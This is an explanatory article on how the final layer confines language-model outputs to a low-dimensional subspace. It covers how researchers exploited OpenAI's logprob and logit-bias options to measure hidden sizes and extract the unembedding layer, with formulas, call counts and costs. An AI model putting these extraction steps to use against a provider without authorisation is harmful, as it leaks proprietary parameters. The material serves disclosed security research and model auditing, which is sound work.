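# Identifying language models from the geometry of their output distributions

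## How the final layer limits a language model's outputs

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), a service that receives a customer's text and returns results. They keep the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, on their own servers, so customers see only the outputs.

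A language model's outputs contain information about its weights. The last step of almost every current model multiplies a short list of numbers by a matrix to produce a much longer list, so the model can produce only a small subset of the outputs that would otherwise be possible, and this subset differs from model to model. Someone who collects enough detailed outputs can identify the subset, and can then measure the model's internal width, tell which model an output came from, or detect that a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Two groups of researchers reached this result at about the same time in early 2024. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) emphasizes its use for holding providers to account, while *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an attack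 that extracts secret parameters.

### From hidden vector to probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of size v. To predict the next token, all the layers except the last convert the preceding text into a vector h, a list of d numbers. The length d is the model's hidden size, and it is usually far smaller than v. For example, Olmo 3 8B, an open model used in one of the tests in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026), has a vocabulary size of 100,352 and a hidden size of 4,096.

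The last layer holds the unembedding matrix W. It has v rows and d columns, so each token has a row of d numbers. To score a token, the model multiplies each entry of the token's row by the matching entry of h and adds up the products. The score is the token's logit, and the full list of v logits is the matrix product Wh. (Nearly all current models normalise h just before this step, which narrows the possible outputs further but changes nothing in the argument below.)

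Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓᵥ)).

APIs that give out this kind of information mostly return the logarithms of the probabilities, or logprobs. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

logprobᵢ = ℓᵢ − c, where c = log(exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓᵥ)).

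The constant c is the same for every token in one output, but it changes from one output to the next, and the API does not report it. Adding 5 to every logit would add 5 to c and leave every probability unchanged. Logprobs therefore give only the differences between logits, which seems at first to be an obstacle to any test that relies on exact logit values.

### Why the outputs fill at most d dimensions

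Write the columns of W as u₁, u₂ and so on, up to the dth. Multiplying W by h means taking h₁ copies of the first column, h₂ copies of the second, and adding everything up:

Wh = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … (d terms).

The model's logits are therefore always a weighted sum of the same d columns, whatever text it has read. The set of all such sums is a subspace, a flat sheet through the origin, and it has at most d dimensions because d vectors cannot span more. The dimension is smaller than d only if some column is a weighted sum of the others.

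The proof holds however the earlier layers compute h, whether they are a transformer or any other network, and with any training data and any hidden instructions before the prompt. The sheet is called the model's output subspace, or its image in some papers. For Olmo 3 8B, it has 4,096 of the 100,352 dimensions, or about 4%. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gave the limit its usual name, the softmax bottleneck.

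The unknown constant c remains, and centring removes it. Take the logprobs of one output and subtract their mean. The mean of the logprobs is the mean of the logits minus c, so for each token

(ℓᵢ − c) − (mean logit − c) = ℓᵢ − mean logit.

The constant cancels, so centred logprobs exactly equal centred logits, even though nobody outside the company sees the logits. Centring is also linear. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) writes it as multiplication by a matrix C, the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/v. Centred logprobs are therefore CWh. Since CW, like W, has v rows and d columns, the proof above applies to it, and centred logprobs also lie in a subspace of dimension at most d.

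Skipping the centring step does limited damage. Raw logprobs are Wh minus c times the all-ones vector, so they lie in the span of the d columns and one extra vector, and a person who forgot to centre would count at most one dimension too many. Nor does the argument need the full vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues point out that any fixed subset of tokens will do for measuring the dimension, provided that it has more than d members. (With logprobs, where centring uses up one dimension, it is safer to take a few more.)

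### A model with four tokens

A model small enough to check by hand illustrates all of this. Let v = 4 and d = 2, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Suppose the earlier layers produce h = (1, 2).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Centred logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.087 | −2.440 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.237 | −1.440 | 0.5 |
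| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.644 | −0.440 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.032 | −3.440 | −1.5 |

For any h, the logits of this model are h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁ − h₂. Adding the logits of tokens 2 and 4 makes h₂ disappear and leaves 2h₁, which is twice the logit of token 1. Passing to logprobs subtracts c twice on the left and twice on the right, so the equation still holds:

logprob₂ + logprob₄ = 2 × logprob₁.

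In the table, −1.440 − 3.440 and 2 × (−2.440) both equal −4.880. In terms of probabilities, the same rule is p₂ × p₄ = p₁², and every distribution this model produces satisfies it. A probability distribution over four tokens normally has three degrees of freedom, but this model's distributions have only two.

The logits also satisfy a simpler-looking rule, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = ℓ₃, but an outsider cannot use it. It has two logits on the left and one on the right, so c does not cancel, and the logprobs in the table do not satisfy it (−3.880 against −0.440). Only rules with equal total weight on both sides carry over to the logprobs. A model whose W has full rank has v − d independent rules for its logits, and in general v − d − 1 of them carry over, which is one rule in this example and 96,255 for Olmo 3 8B.

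If the last row of W changes from (2, −1) to (2, −1.1) and h stays at (1, 2), the logit of token 4 drops from 0 to −0.2 and the probabilities become about 0.088, 0.238, 0.648 and 0.026. A user would find it hard to tell the two models apart. But logprob₂ + logprob₄ is now −5.069 and twice logprob₁ is −4.869, so the changed model fails the test by 0.2. It satisfies a different rule, logprob₂ + 0.1 × logprob₃ + logprob₄ = 2.1 × logprob₁, which the original model fails.

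Neither test uses h. The person checking an output does not need to know the prompt, and one complete set of logprobs is enough.

### Rank and singular values

An outsider does not have W and cannot read the rules off its rows, but she can collect outputs. Suppose she centres the logprobs of n outputs and makes them the columns of a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the largest number of columns she can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Because the matrix is the product of CW and a matrix of hidden vectors, its rank cannot exceed the hidden size d, however many outputs she collects. Each new output normally raises the rank by one until it reaches d, so she can find the hidden size by seeing where the rank stops growing. Any d linearly independent outputs describe the whole output subspace, and she can test whether a further output lies in it by checking whether that output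 is a weighted sum of those d.

Three hidden vectors are enough for the four-token model (with its original W). For h = (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the centred logprobs are

- (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5)
- (0, −1, 0, 1)
- (−0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −1.25)

The top line equals the middle line plus twice the bottom line. The rank is 2, and so is d.

Rounding errors in real outputs inflate the rank, because even a tiny error in a column makes it count as new. The rank can instead be estimated from singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors spreads out along a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest spread. Without rounding errors, the rank is the number of singular values above zero. For the three outputs just listed, the singular values are about 2.95, 1.02 and 0. If an API rounded the logprobs to three decimals, the last value would no longer be exactly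 zero, but it would stay below 0.002, too small to mistake for a real dimension. To find the same sharp drop on a full-size model, Carlini and colleagues sort the singular values and look for the largest ratio between one value and the next.

This measures the number of dimensions the model really uses, which can be smaller than its nominal hidden size. GPT-2 Small, an older open model from OpenAI, has a hidden size of 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757. They then examined its hidden vectors directly and found only 757 distinct directions at the model's default numerical precision. The missing directions appeared at higher precision, with much smaller singular values than the rest. Of the six open models they tried, this was the only one whose measurement clearly differed from its nominal hidden size, and it seems safe to assume that most models have full rank.

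Yang and colleagues also used rank in their original work on the softmax bottleneck, to study whether a model with this kind of output layer could ever learn a language perfectly. The language's true logprobs form a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. A model can match this table only if its logits, plus some constant for each row, reproduce it. The logits have rank at most d, and adding a constant to each row changes the rank by at most 1. So if the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must get at least one context wrong, no matter how powerful its earlier layers are.

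Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language has a very high rank, perhaps as high as the vocabulary size, at a time when models' hidden sizes were in the hundreds. They conceded that this is hard to prove because nobody knows the true probabilities, so they relied on indirect evidence. A model that averages several softmaxes, and so escapes the limit, predicted text better on standard benchmarks. They treated the bottleneck as a defect to repair and did not discuss identifying models. Identification does not depend on their conjecture, because a model with d well below v would still have its own subspace even if English had a low rank.

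### Why two models almost never share a subspace

Outputs of the changed four-token model still pass the old test when h₂ = 0, because their error is 0.1 × h₂. The two models' outputs lie on different planes in the same three-dimensional space, and two such planes must meet in a line, which contains the outputs that pass.

This crowding does not occur at realistic sizes. The centred logprobs of a model shaped like Olmo 3 8B lie in a space of 100,351 dimensions. Two subspaces of 4,096 dimensions each, placed at random in that space, meet only at the origin, which is the output that gives every token the same probability. An output could fall in another model's subspace by accident only if it satisfied all 96,255 of that model's rules.

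Trained matrices are not random, and two models that learned from similar text may well have similar matrices, so this argument is about likelihood and is not a proof. But a match requires exactly the same subspace. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them in many small steps, and nothing in that process would steer two separate runs to the same one. Finlayson and colleagues consider a match between different models unlikely unless someone designed it. The obvious way to get a match is to copy W. If a company retrains only the earlier layers of a model and keeps the last one unchanged, it produces a different model with the same output subspace.

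### What the outputs leave undetermined

The subspace determines W only up to multiplication on the right by an invertible d-by-d matrix G, and no number of queries can remove this ambiguity. Replacing W with WG and every hidden vector h with G⁻¹h leaves the logits unchanged, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh. In the four-token model, let G have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The rows of W become (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and h becomes (−1, 2), but the logits are still 1, 2, 3 and 0.

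Carlini and colleagues show that changes to a transformer's earlier layers can offset the multiplication of W by an invertible d × d matrix G, so two models with different weights and different W can give identical outputs on every prompt. In models that normalise their hidden vectors, the earlier layers can offset G only if it is a rotation or reflection, which in theory cuts the number of undetermined values from d² to about half of that. However, the researchers' only efficient method recovers W up to a general G. Logprobs add a small ambiguity, because adding the same d numbers to every row of W shifts all the logits equally and so doesn't change any probability.

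These gaps are small compared with what the outputs reveal. In Olmo 3 8B, G has about 17 million entries, while the unembedding matrix W has about 411 million. The gaps do not affect identification, because the columns of WG span the same subspace as the columns of W. However, this also means that someone who has recovered only WG can construct new outputs that pass the subspace test.

### Signatures and fingerprints

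Finlayson and colleagues use "signature" to mean a constraint that identifies a model and that its outputs satisfy without anyone having built it in. The simplest example is the linear signature, which is that the outputs lie in the model's output subspace. Any model with d sufficiently below v has a linear signature. Changing the weights that produce a signature will usually change or destroy it.

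A fingerprint should survive if someone copies a model and fine-tunes it, meaning that they train it further on their own data, and ideally the copier should not notice it. Makers often add fingerprints on purpose, for example by training the model to give a telltale reply to a secret prompt. Others arise without being added, such as habits in the way a model writes out its reasoning, so origin alone does not distinguish a fingerprint from a signature. Finlayson and colleagues decline to call their own signature a fingerprint because it is neither robust nor stealthy. Usage is not settled, however, and Zhiguang Yang and Hanzhou Wu, who took up the subspace test in 2024, did call it a fingerprint.

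The distinction between a fingerprint and a signature affects how to interpret a failed test. If a suspect model lacks a good fingerprint, that is some evidence that it has a different ancestry. A missing linear signature is much weaker evidence of this, because changing a single entry of W by 0.1 broke the signature in the four-token model. The same fragility makes the signature useful to a customer who wants to know whether a provider has altered the final layer since last week.

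## Recovering full distributions from OpenAI's API in early 2024

In early 2024, OpenAI's API did not return enough data for customers to run such a check on its models. The check requires the logprobs of more than d tokens, which means thousands for a large model, but the API returned at most the five most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, describes the setting that controls this number, which accepts whole numbers from 0 to 5.

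To obtain the rest, Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues both used a second option, the logit bias, which let a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax turned them into probabilities. Its ordinary uses included blocking unwanted words. According to Carlini and colleagues, each call could bias up to 300 tokens, by anything from −100 to 100. A large bias pushed an unlikely token into the top five, where its logprob became visible. Because the customer knew the size of the bias, she could calculate what the logprob would have been without it. This worked until Carlini and colleagues reported it to OpenAI, which then stopped biases from affecting the top logprobs.

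### Removing the effect of the bias

Without a bias, the logprob of token i is ℓᵢ − c, where c is the unknown constant for that output. Adding a bias B to the token's logit gives

log p′ᵢ = ℓᵢ + B − c′,

where the prime marks a value from the biased call. The constant has changed from c to c′ because it depends on all the logits, including the one that the customer has just raised. She knows neither constant. However, every token in the same response shares c′, so she can cancel it by comparing token i with a token that she left alone. The best choice is the token that was most likely before any bias, called "top" here. Its biased logprob is log p′_top = ℓ_top − c′, and subtracting gives

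log p′ᵢ − log p′_top = ℓᵢ + B − ℓ_top.

Without the bias, the same subtraction gives log pᵢ − log p_top = ℓᵢ − ℓ_top. Putting the two together,

log pᵢ = log p′ᵢ − B − log p′_top + log p_top.

The customer chose B, and the biased call returns both primed values. A single unbiased call gives log p_top, which she can use for every token she looks up.

In the four-token model from the previous section, with h = (1, 2), the logits are 1, 2, 3 and 0. Suppose its API returns only the top two logprobs. An unbiased call returns token 3 at −0.440 and token 2 at −1.440, and says nothing about token 4. Adding a bias of 5 to token 4 changes the logits to 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the constant rises from 3.440 to 5.185. The API now returns token 4 at −0.185 and token 3 at −2.185, so

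log p₄ = −0.185 − 5 + 2.185 − 0.440 = −3.440,

which is the correct value. Another call with the same bias on token 1 gives −2.440. The customer now has all four logprobs after three calls, and can confirm that the second and fourth add up to twice the first.

The list has five places, so she can bias four tokens at once and still see the reference token, because only the biased tokens can overtake it. The bias must be large enough to lift even the least likely token into the list. Carlini and colleagues found that for most models, on the prompts they used, no token was behind the top one by more than the maximum bias the API allowed.

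Chen and Gong (2026) later found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that even the logits' shared constant, which logprobs do not reveal, leaks through rounding when the bias is added.

### Why four tokens per call beat five

The reference token takes up one of the five places, which seems wasteful. Both groups also derived a method that fills all five places with new tokens. It uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1: whatever probability the five biased tokens do not have must belong to the rest of the vocabulary, and the size of this remainder shows how much the bias inflated the five. If S is the sum of the five biased probabilities, then

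pᵢ = p′ᵢ / (e^B × (1 − S) + S).

This is correct in theory, and it works in the small example. With a bias of 5 on token 4 alone, p′₄ and S are both 0.831. The denominator is then 148.4 × 0.169 + 0.831, or about 25.9, so p₄ is 0.032.

With a bias of 100, the other three tokens together have a probability of about 10⁻⁴². In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, S = 1 − 10⁻⁴² rounds to 1, and the information is lost. With the reference method, token 3 would have a logprob of about −97, which a computer can store easily, and the formula would still return −3.440.

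A smaller bias protects the remainder but may fail to bring an unlikely token into the list. Carlini and colleagues describe a program by Justin Chiu that starts with a small bias and raises it only for tokens that have not yet appeared. In their own tests, the method with five new tokens per call was less precise than the method with four, and slower because it had to repeat so many calls with adjusted biases.

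### The cost of a complete output

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost for a model resembling gpt-3.5-turbo, one of OpenAI's most popular models at the time. They assumed a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hidden size of 4,096, five logprobs per call and a maximum bias of 100.

| Method | Number of calls (formula) | Calls per output | Price of 4,096 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logprobs, one token at a time | v log(B/ε) | 800,000 | $16,384 |
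| Five new tokens per call | v/k | 20,000 | $410 |
| Reference token, four new tokens per call | v/(k − 1) | 25,000 | $512 |
| Reference tokens, API alternating among n = 4 outputs | nv/(k − 2) | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Output subspace already known | proportional to d | 800 | – |

The last column gives the price of collecting enough outputs to describe the whole output subspace, which works out to $5 per million calls. Numerical stability raises the number of calls from 20,000 to 25,000.

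The first row is an older method. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already used logit bias to recover full distributions, from which it reconstructed prompts that a service had hidden from its users. The method raises the bias on one token until the model chooses it, then narrows down the exact bias by repeatedly halving the range. The table's figure of 800,000 calls looks like an underestimate, because it allows only 8 calls per token, the base-10 logarithm of 100/ε, where ε is the target precision of 0.000001. Halving takes the base-2 logarithm, which is about 27 calls per token, or 2.7 million in all.

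OpenAI charged by the token rather than by the call. Carlini and colleagues report that gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to each call, so the shortest call, with one token in and one out, cost nine tokens and revealed four logits. They improved on this by making one call generate a longer answer. The customer gives some token x a large bias, which makes the model write x repeatedly, and gives four other tokens a slightly smaller bias, which makes them fill the rest of the list each time. Each repetition of x extends the context, so each position reveals the four tokens' logits in a new context. By their formula, a ten-token answer would cost 18 tokens and reveal 40 logits. Those logits cover four tokens in ten contexts, whereas ten separate calls could have covered 40 tokens in one context. The longer answer is still useful because mapping the subspace requires many contexts as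 well as many tokens.

### When the same query gives different answers

OpenAI's API did not always return the same numbers for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the company may have been running several copies of the model on different hardware, with slightly different results. They treat the API as choosing at random among n fixed outputs.

Collecting a complete output takes thousands of calls, so this variation could easily ruin it. A customer who combines different tokens' logprobs from two copies gets an output that neither copy produced. If the copies share the same W, each copy's output lies in the output subspace, but a mixture of the two generally does not.

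The solution is to leave the two most likely tokens unbiased. The difference between their logprobs equals the difference between their logits, however the other tokens are biased, so it can identify the copy that answered. In the four-token model, the logprobs of tokens 3 and 2 differ by exactly 1, with or without the bias on token 4. If some calls gave a difference of 1 and others gave 1.002, the customer would sort the responses into two groups and complete the distribution from one of them.

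Only three of the five places are then free for new tokens, and with four equally likely copies, only one call in four belongs to the chosen pile. Covering 100,000 tokens therefore takes 4 × 100,000 / 3 calls, or about 133,000. The method relies on a small number of fixed outputs. If a provider added fresh random noise to the logits at every call, no label would recur often enough to complete a pile.

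### The shortcut through a known subspace

Someone who already has the output subspace can skip most of these calls, because a few of an output's logprobs determine all the others. In the four-token model, suppose the customer has earlier collected two complete outputs, which came from h = (1, 0) and h = (0, 1). She writes each as differences from token 3:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
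| First stored output | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Second stored output | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| New output | −2 | −1 | ? |

She has read only tokens 1, 2 and 3 of the new output, which must be a weighted sum of the stored outputs. Token 1 shows that the second stored output has weight 2, and token 2 shows that the first has weight 1. Token 4 must therefore be 1 − 4 = −3 relative to token 3, so she can calculate its logprob as −0.440 − 3 = −3.440 without biasing token 4.

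In general this takes d differences, which require d + 1 logprobs. For a hidden size of 4,096, the customer reads 4,097 logprobs instead of 100,000. At five tokens per call, 4,096 tokens take about 819 calls, which is presumably the source of the 800 in the cost table. The stable method covers four tokens per call, so it takes 1,024 calls.

The customer can use this shortcut only after collecting 4,096 complete outputs in the ordinary way, which takes about 102 million calls at 25,000 calls each. But one person can do this and publish the result for everyone else, and it remains valid until the provider changes W. The shortcut alone can't detect such a change, because it builds each completed output from old outputs, so the result always lies in the old subspace. To detect an altered final layer, she has to read some further tokens directly and compare them with the predictions.

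The choice of tokens also matters. If the rows of W for two tokens are nearly the same, the second token's logprob adds almost no information, and small measurement errors grow into large errors in the weights. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, encountered this problem when they also used a subset of the logprobs, in their case to recover hidden prompts. They got better results from d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than from the first d in the vocabulary. They did not fill in the missing logprobs, since d + 1 logprobs normally contain everything the full output reveals about the hidden vector. They calculated that gpt-3.5-turbo would require about 4,600 logprobs per output instead of 100,277, so 21 successive outputs would take fewer logprobs than a single full one. The extra outputs helped in tests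 on Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, where the method recovered 51% of hidden prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

### Precision, with and without logprobs

Carlini and colleagues measured in bits how closely the recovered logits agreed with the true ones. An agreement of b bits corresponds to an error of 2⁻ᵇ, so 23 bits mean an error of about 0.0000001.

| Method | What the API returns | Bits of precision | Calls per logit |
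|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token, four new tokens per call | Top five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five new tokens per call | Top five logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Lowering one token by 1 | Top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Search, one token at a time | Top token, no logprobs | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Search, many tokens at once | Top token, no logprobs | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| The same, with balanced biases | Top token, no logprobs | 18.0 | 3.7 |

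The third row is for an imaginary API that returns one logprob and allows only a bias of −1, which is far stricter than OpenAI's. Lowering a token's logit makes every other token slightly more likely, including the top one. In the four-token model, a bias of −1 on token 4 raises the logprob of token 3, the top token, from −0.440 to −0.420, and from this the customer can calculate that token 4 has a probability of 0.032. The precision is poor because the change is tiny for unlikely tokens. If a token had a probability of one in a billion, the top logprob would change by less than a billionth, and the change would be lost to rounding.

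The last three methods use no logprobs. With the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero, the API returns the token with the highest logit, so the customer can test whether a given bias makes it return token 4. A bias of 5 is enough, but 2.5 is not. Halving the interval gives 3.75 and then 3.125, which are both enough, and further halving closes in on 3, the true gap between the logits of tokens 3 and 4. Morris and colleagues used this search on one token at a time.

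Carlini and colleagues sped up the search by biasing many tokens together. If 300 tokens have biases and one of them wins, its biased logit must be at least as high as each of the others, so a single answer gives hundreds of inequalities. The customer keeps a range of possible values for every logit and narrows the ranges after each call. At first the researchers set each bias according to the midpoint of the token's range, but some tokens then won much more often than others, and these predictable answers gave the customer little new information. Choosing biases that made the tokens' chances of winning more equal raised the precision to 18 bits and reduced the number of calls to 3.7 per logit. For a vocabulary of 100,000, this is 370,000 calls per output, about 15 times as many as with the top five logprobs.

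A better search method could improve on this only slightly. An answer that names one of about 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits of information. Determining a logit between −100 and 0 to 18 bits of precision requires about 24.6 bits, so it takes at least three calls. Carlini and colleagues point out that this calculation unrealistically assumes that the logits are independent and evenly spread over the range.

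A real model's logits are far from independent, because the d numbers in h determine them all. Finlayson and colleagues therefore argue that withholding logprobs is weak protection once someone has published the output subspace. The search then has to cover only about 4,100 tokens. At 3.7 calls each, that takes roughly 15,000 calls, fewer than the 25,000 needed to recover a complete output with logprobs but no knowledge of the subspace. In practice the customer would want some extra tokens to keep errors from growing. Mapping the subspace without any logprobs would take far more calls, about 1.5 billion, but at $5 per million calls that would cost only around $7,600.

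## Measuring the hidden size of OpenAI's models

A customer who has reconstructed enough of a model's outputs can find its hidden size with one short calculation. Carlini and colleagues did this for five of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five answers were exactly right. Finlayson and colleagues did it for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, but their answer is harder to interpret.

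### The procedure

Carlini and colleagues send the model n random prompts, with n larger than any plausible hidden size. They then compute the singular values of the matrix of output logits and take the position of the largest ratio between successive values as the hidden size.

The largest ratio between consecutive singular values indicates the hidden size better than the largest difference does. The three rounded outputs of the four-token model had singular values of about 2.95, 1.02 and at most 0.002. The largest ratio, which is more than 500, comes after the second value and gives the correct hidden size of 2, whereas the largest difference comes after the first value and would give 1.

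If n is too small, the hidden size cannot be measured, because n outputs cannot span more than n dimensions. Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, gave no usable drop until Carlini and colleagues had sent it slightly more than 2,048 prompts. A customer who doesn't know the hidden size can keep adding outputs. Finlayson and colleagues stop when the rank is 100 less than the number of outputs.

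Measuring the hidden size, d, costs much less than mapping the output subspace, because the customer needs only slightly more than d tokens from each output. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, collecting about 4,100 tokens from each of 4,100 outputs takes 4.2 million calls at four tokens per call. These calls would cost $21 at the prices Finlayson and colleagues assumed, compared with $512 for collecting complete outputs.

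### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the procedure on six models whose hidden sizes they could look up.

| Model | Nominal hidden size | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Finlayson and colleagues recovered the exact hidden sizes, from 512 to 1,024, of several smaller Pythia models. Storing weights less precisely, as companies often do to save memory, did not affect the measurement. Carlini and colleagues compressed LLaMA 7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then to 4, and recovered the same hidden size from the same number of prompts.

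The gap for GPT-2 Small comes from the model itself, whose missing directions vary too little to register at the default precision. An outsider can measure only this effective dimension, the number of directions in which the hidden vector varies by more than rounding error, so even a perfect measurement gives a minimum for the nominal size. (A provider could also make the count too high on purpose, by adding meaningless dimensions to the final layer.)

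Knowing which sizes designers usually choose can help correct an estimate. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rounds its estimates to the nearest multiple of 128, which would change 757 to the correct 768. But it would also change the nearly perfect 1,599 for GPT-2 XL to 1,536, because the true size, 1,600, is not a multiple of 128.

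Carlini and colleagues attribute the missing dimension in Pythia 1.4B to LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a hidden vector's d numbers and so removes one direction. Models with LayerNorm usually then add a learned constant vector, which in principle brings the count back to d. The margin of error allows for this.

The same detail can be used to tell which kind of normalisation a hidden model uses. Points on a line that misses the origin span two dimensions, but the differences between them span only one. In the same way, subtracting the average output from every output cancels the constant vector, so the measured size of a model with LayerNorm falls by one. The main alternative, RMSNorm, does not subtract a mean during normalisation, and the measured size of a model that uses it stays the same. Carlini and colleagues checked this on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, then found that the measured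 sizes of OpenAI's ada and babbage also fell by one.

### OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues had known of the method since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. OpenAI gave them permission to try it on five models, and they collected the outputs using the technique that recovers four tokens per call.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Error in the recovered final layer | Cost of recovering the final layer |
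|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | – | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | – | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | – | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had not previously confirmed the sizes of the first three models. It had since retired them and saw no harm in publishing their sizes. It also confirmed the measurements for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish them, and they deleted the data.

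OpenAI's confirmation is unusually good evidence for an attack on a commercial system. On the open models, the researchers could have adjusted their method until it gave the answers they already knew. They did not know the hidden sizes of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI confirmed all five of their results. The results also show that babbage-002's hidden size is a quarter smaller than babbage's, so the two models cannot have the same final layer despite their similar names.

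The two gpt-3.5-turbo models had the same published limit on the number of calls, 40 million, but one cost four times as much as the other. The seven tokens of overhead on every chat call probably explain most of the difference.

### Recovering the final layer

The calculation that gives the hidden size also gives an approximate copy of the final layer, W, if the outputs cover the whole vocabulary. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to compute singular values, also returns a set of perpendicular directions, one for each singular value. Carlini and colleagues keep the first d directions and multiply each by its singular value. The result is WG, where G is a d-by-d matrix that no number of queries can determine.

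Because of G, they could not compare the recovered matrix with the real one entry by entry. They first found the G that brought the two closest together, using a separate least-squares fit for each column of W, and then computed the root mean square of the remaining differences. This error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 for the six open models, 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. By comparison, the weights of a randomly initialised model differed from the real ones by about 0.02.

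Fitting G uses the true weights, but this makes the test only slightly easier because G has few entries compared with W. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. For a matrix of that shape, the best G would reduce the error of an unrelated random guess by only about 7%, so fitting G could not produce errors 30 or more times smaller than those of random weights.

Carlini and colleagues write that they recovered the layer from all five of OpenAI's models, but in their notes to the results they say that they did not do so for the last three, to keep the weights secure. They therefore demonstrated the recovery only on ada and babbage, and extrapolated the costs for the other three.

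The recovered layer is a small part of a model, accounting for 131 million of about 7 billion parameters in LLaMA 7B. The method cannot recover earlier layers because it relies on the last step being linear, and the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer.

They also suggest that G itself might be recoverable if a company stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. Of all the possible matrices WG, only the right one would have entries that fit such a coarse grid. Finding that matrix is intractable in general, but may be easier in particular cases.

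### The open estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues, who had no agreement with OpenAI to withhold anything, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 between 1 and 19 February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They treat this as an upper limit and guess that the true hidden size is 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. For example, if 504 of the outputs were corrupted, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600.

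An output with even one wrong logprob will normally fall outside the output subspace and add a dimension. Such errors could plausibly have occurred. OpenAI's API runs slightly different copies of the model, which Finlayson and colleagues told apart by the difference between the two highest logprobs. If two copies happened to have the same difference, the researchers would have mistaken them for one copy and combined logprobs from both into one false output.

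However, for this explanation to hold, between 504 and 554 of the outputs would have to be corrupt, or about one in eleven or twelve. The errors would also have to be fairly large, because small ones would produce small singular values, and there would still be a visible drop at 4,096, followed by another at 4,600.

Reanalyzing the collected outputs could settle the question. If a steady share of them is corrupt, the count keeps rising as more outputs are included. With a hidden size of 4,096 and 504 corrupt outputs in 6,000, a random selection of 5,000 would have its drop near 4,516 instead of 4,600. If nothing is corrupt, the drop stays in the same place. Testing whether each output is a weighted sum of the others could also identify the corrupt ones. A good output would pass, because the thousands of other good ones span the subspace, but a corrupt one would normally fail.

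The argument from powers of two is weaker than the argument from errors. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, and the LLaMA family includes models with hidden sizes of 5,120 and 6,656. None of these is a power of two, but all are multiples of 128. The only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608, which would explain the measurement without assuming that any outputs were corrupted and seems at least as likely as 4,096.

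OpenAI's confirmation of the other gpt-3.5-turbo measurements doesn't help choose between them. Carlini and colleagues studied the 1106 and instruct versions, while Finlayson and colleagues studied 0125, and OpenAI could have changed the hidden size between versions.

### From hidden size to number of parameters

Finlayson and colleagues then inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses about 7 billion parameters to process each token, since most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have about that many. A very different number would make the model unusually narrow or wide, and such models often perform worse.

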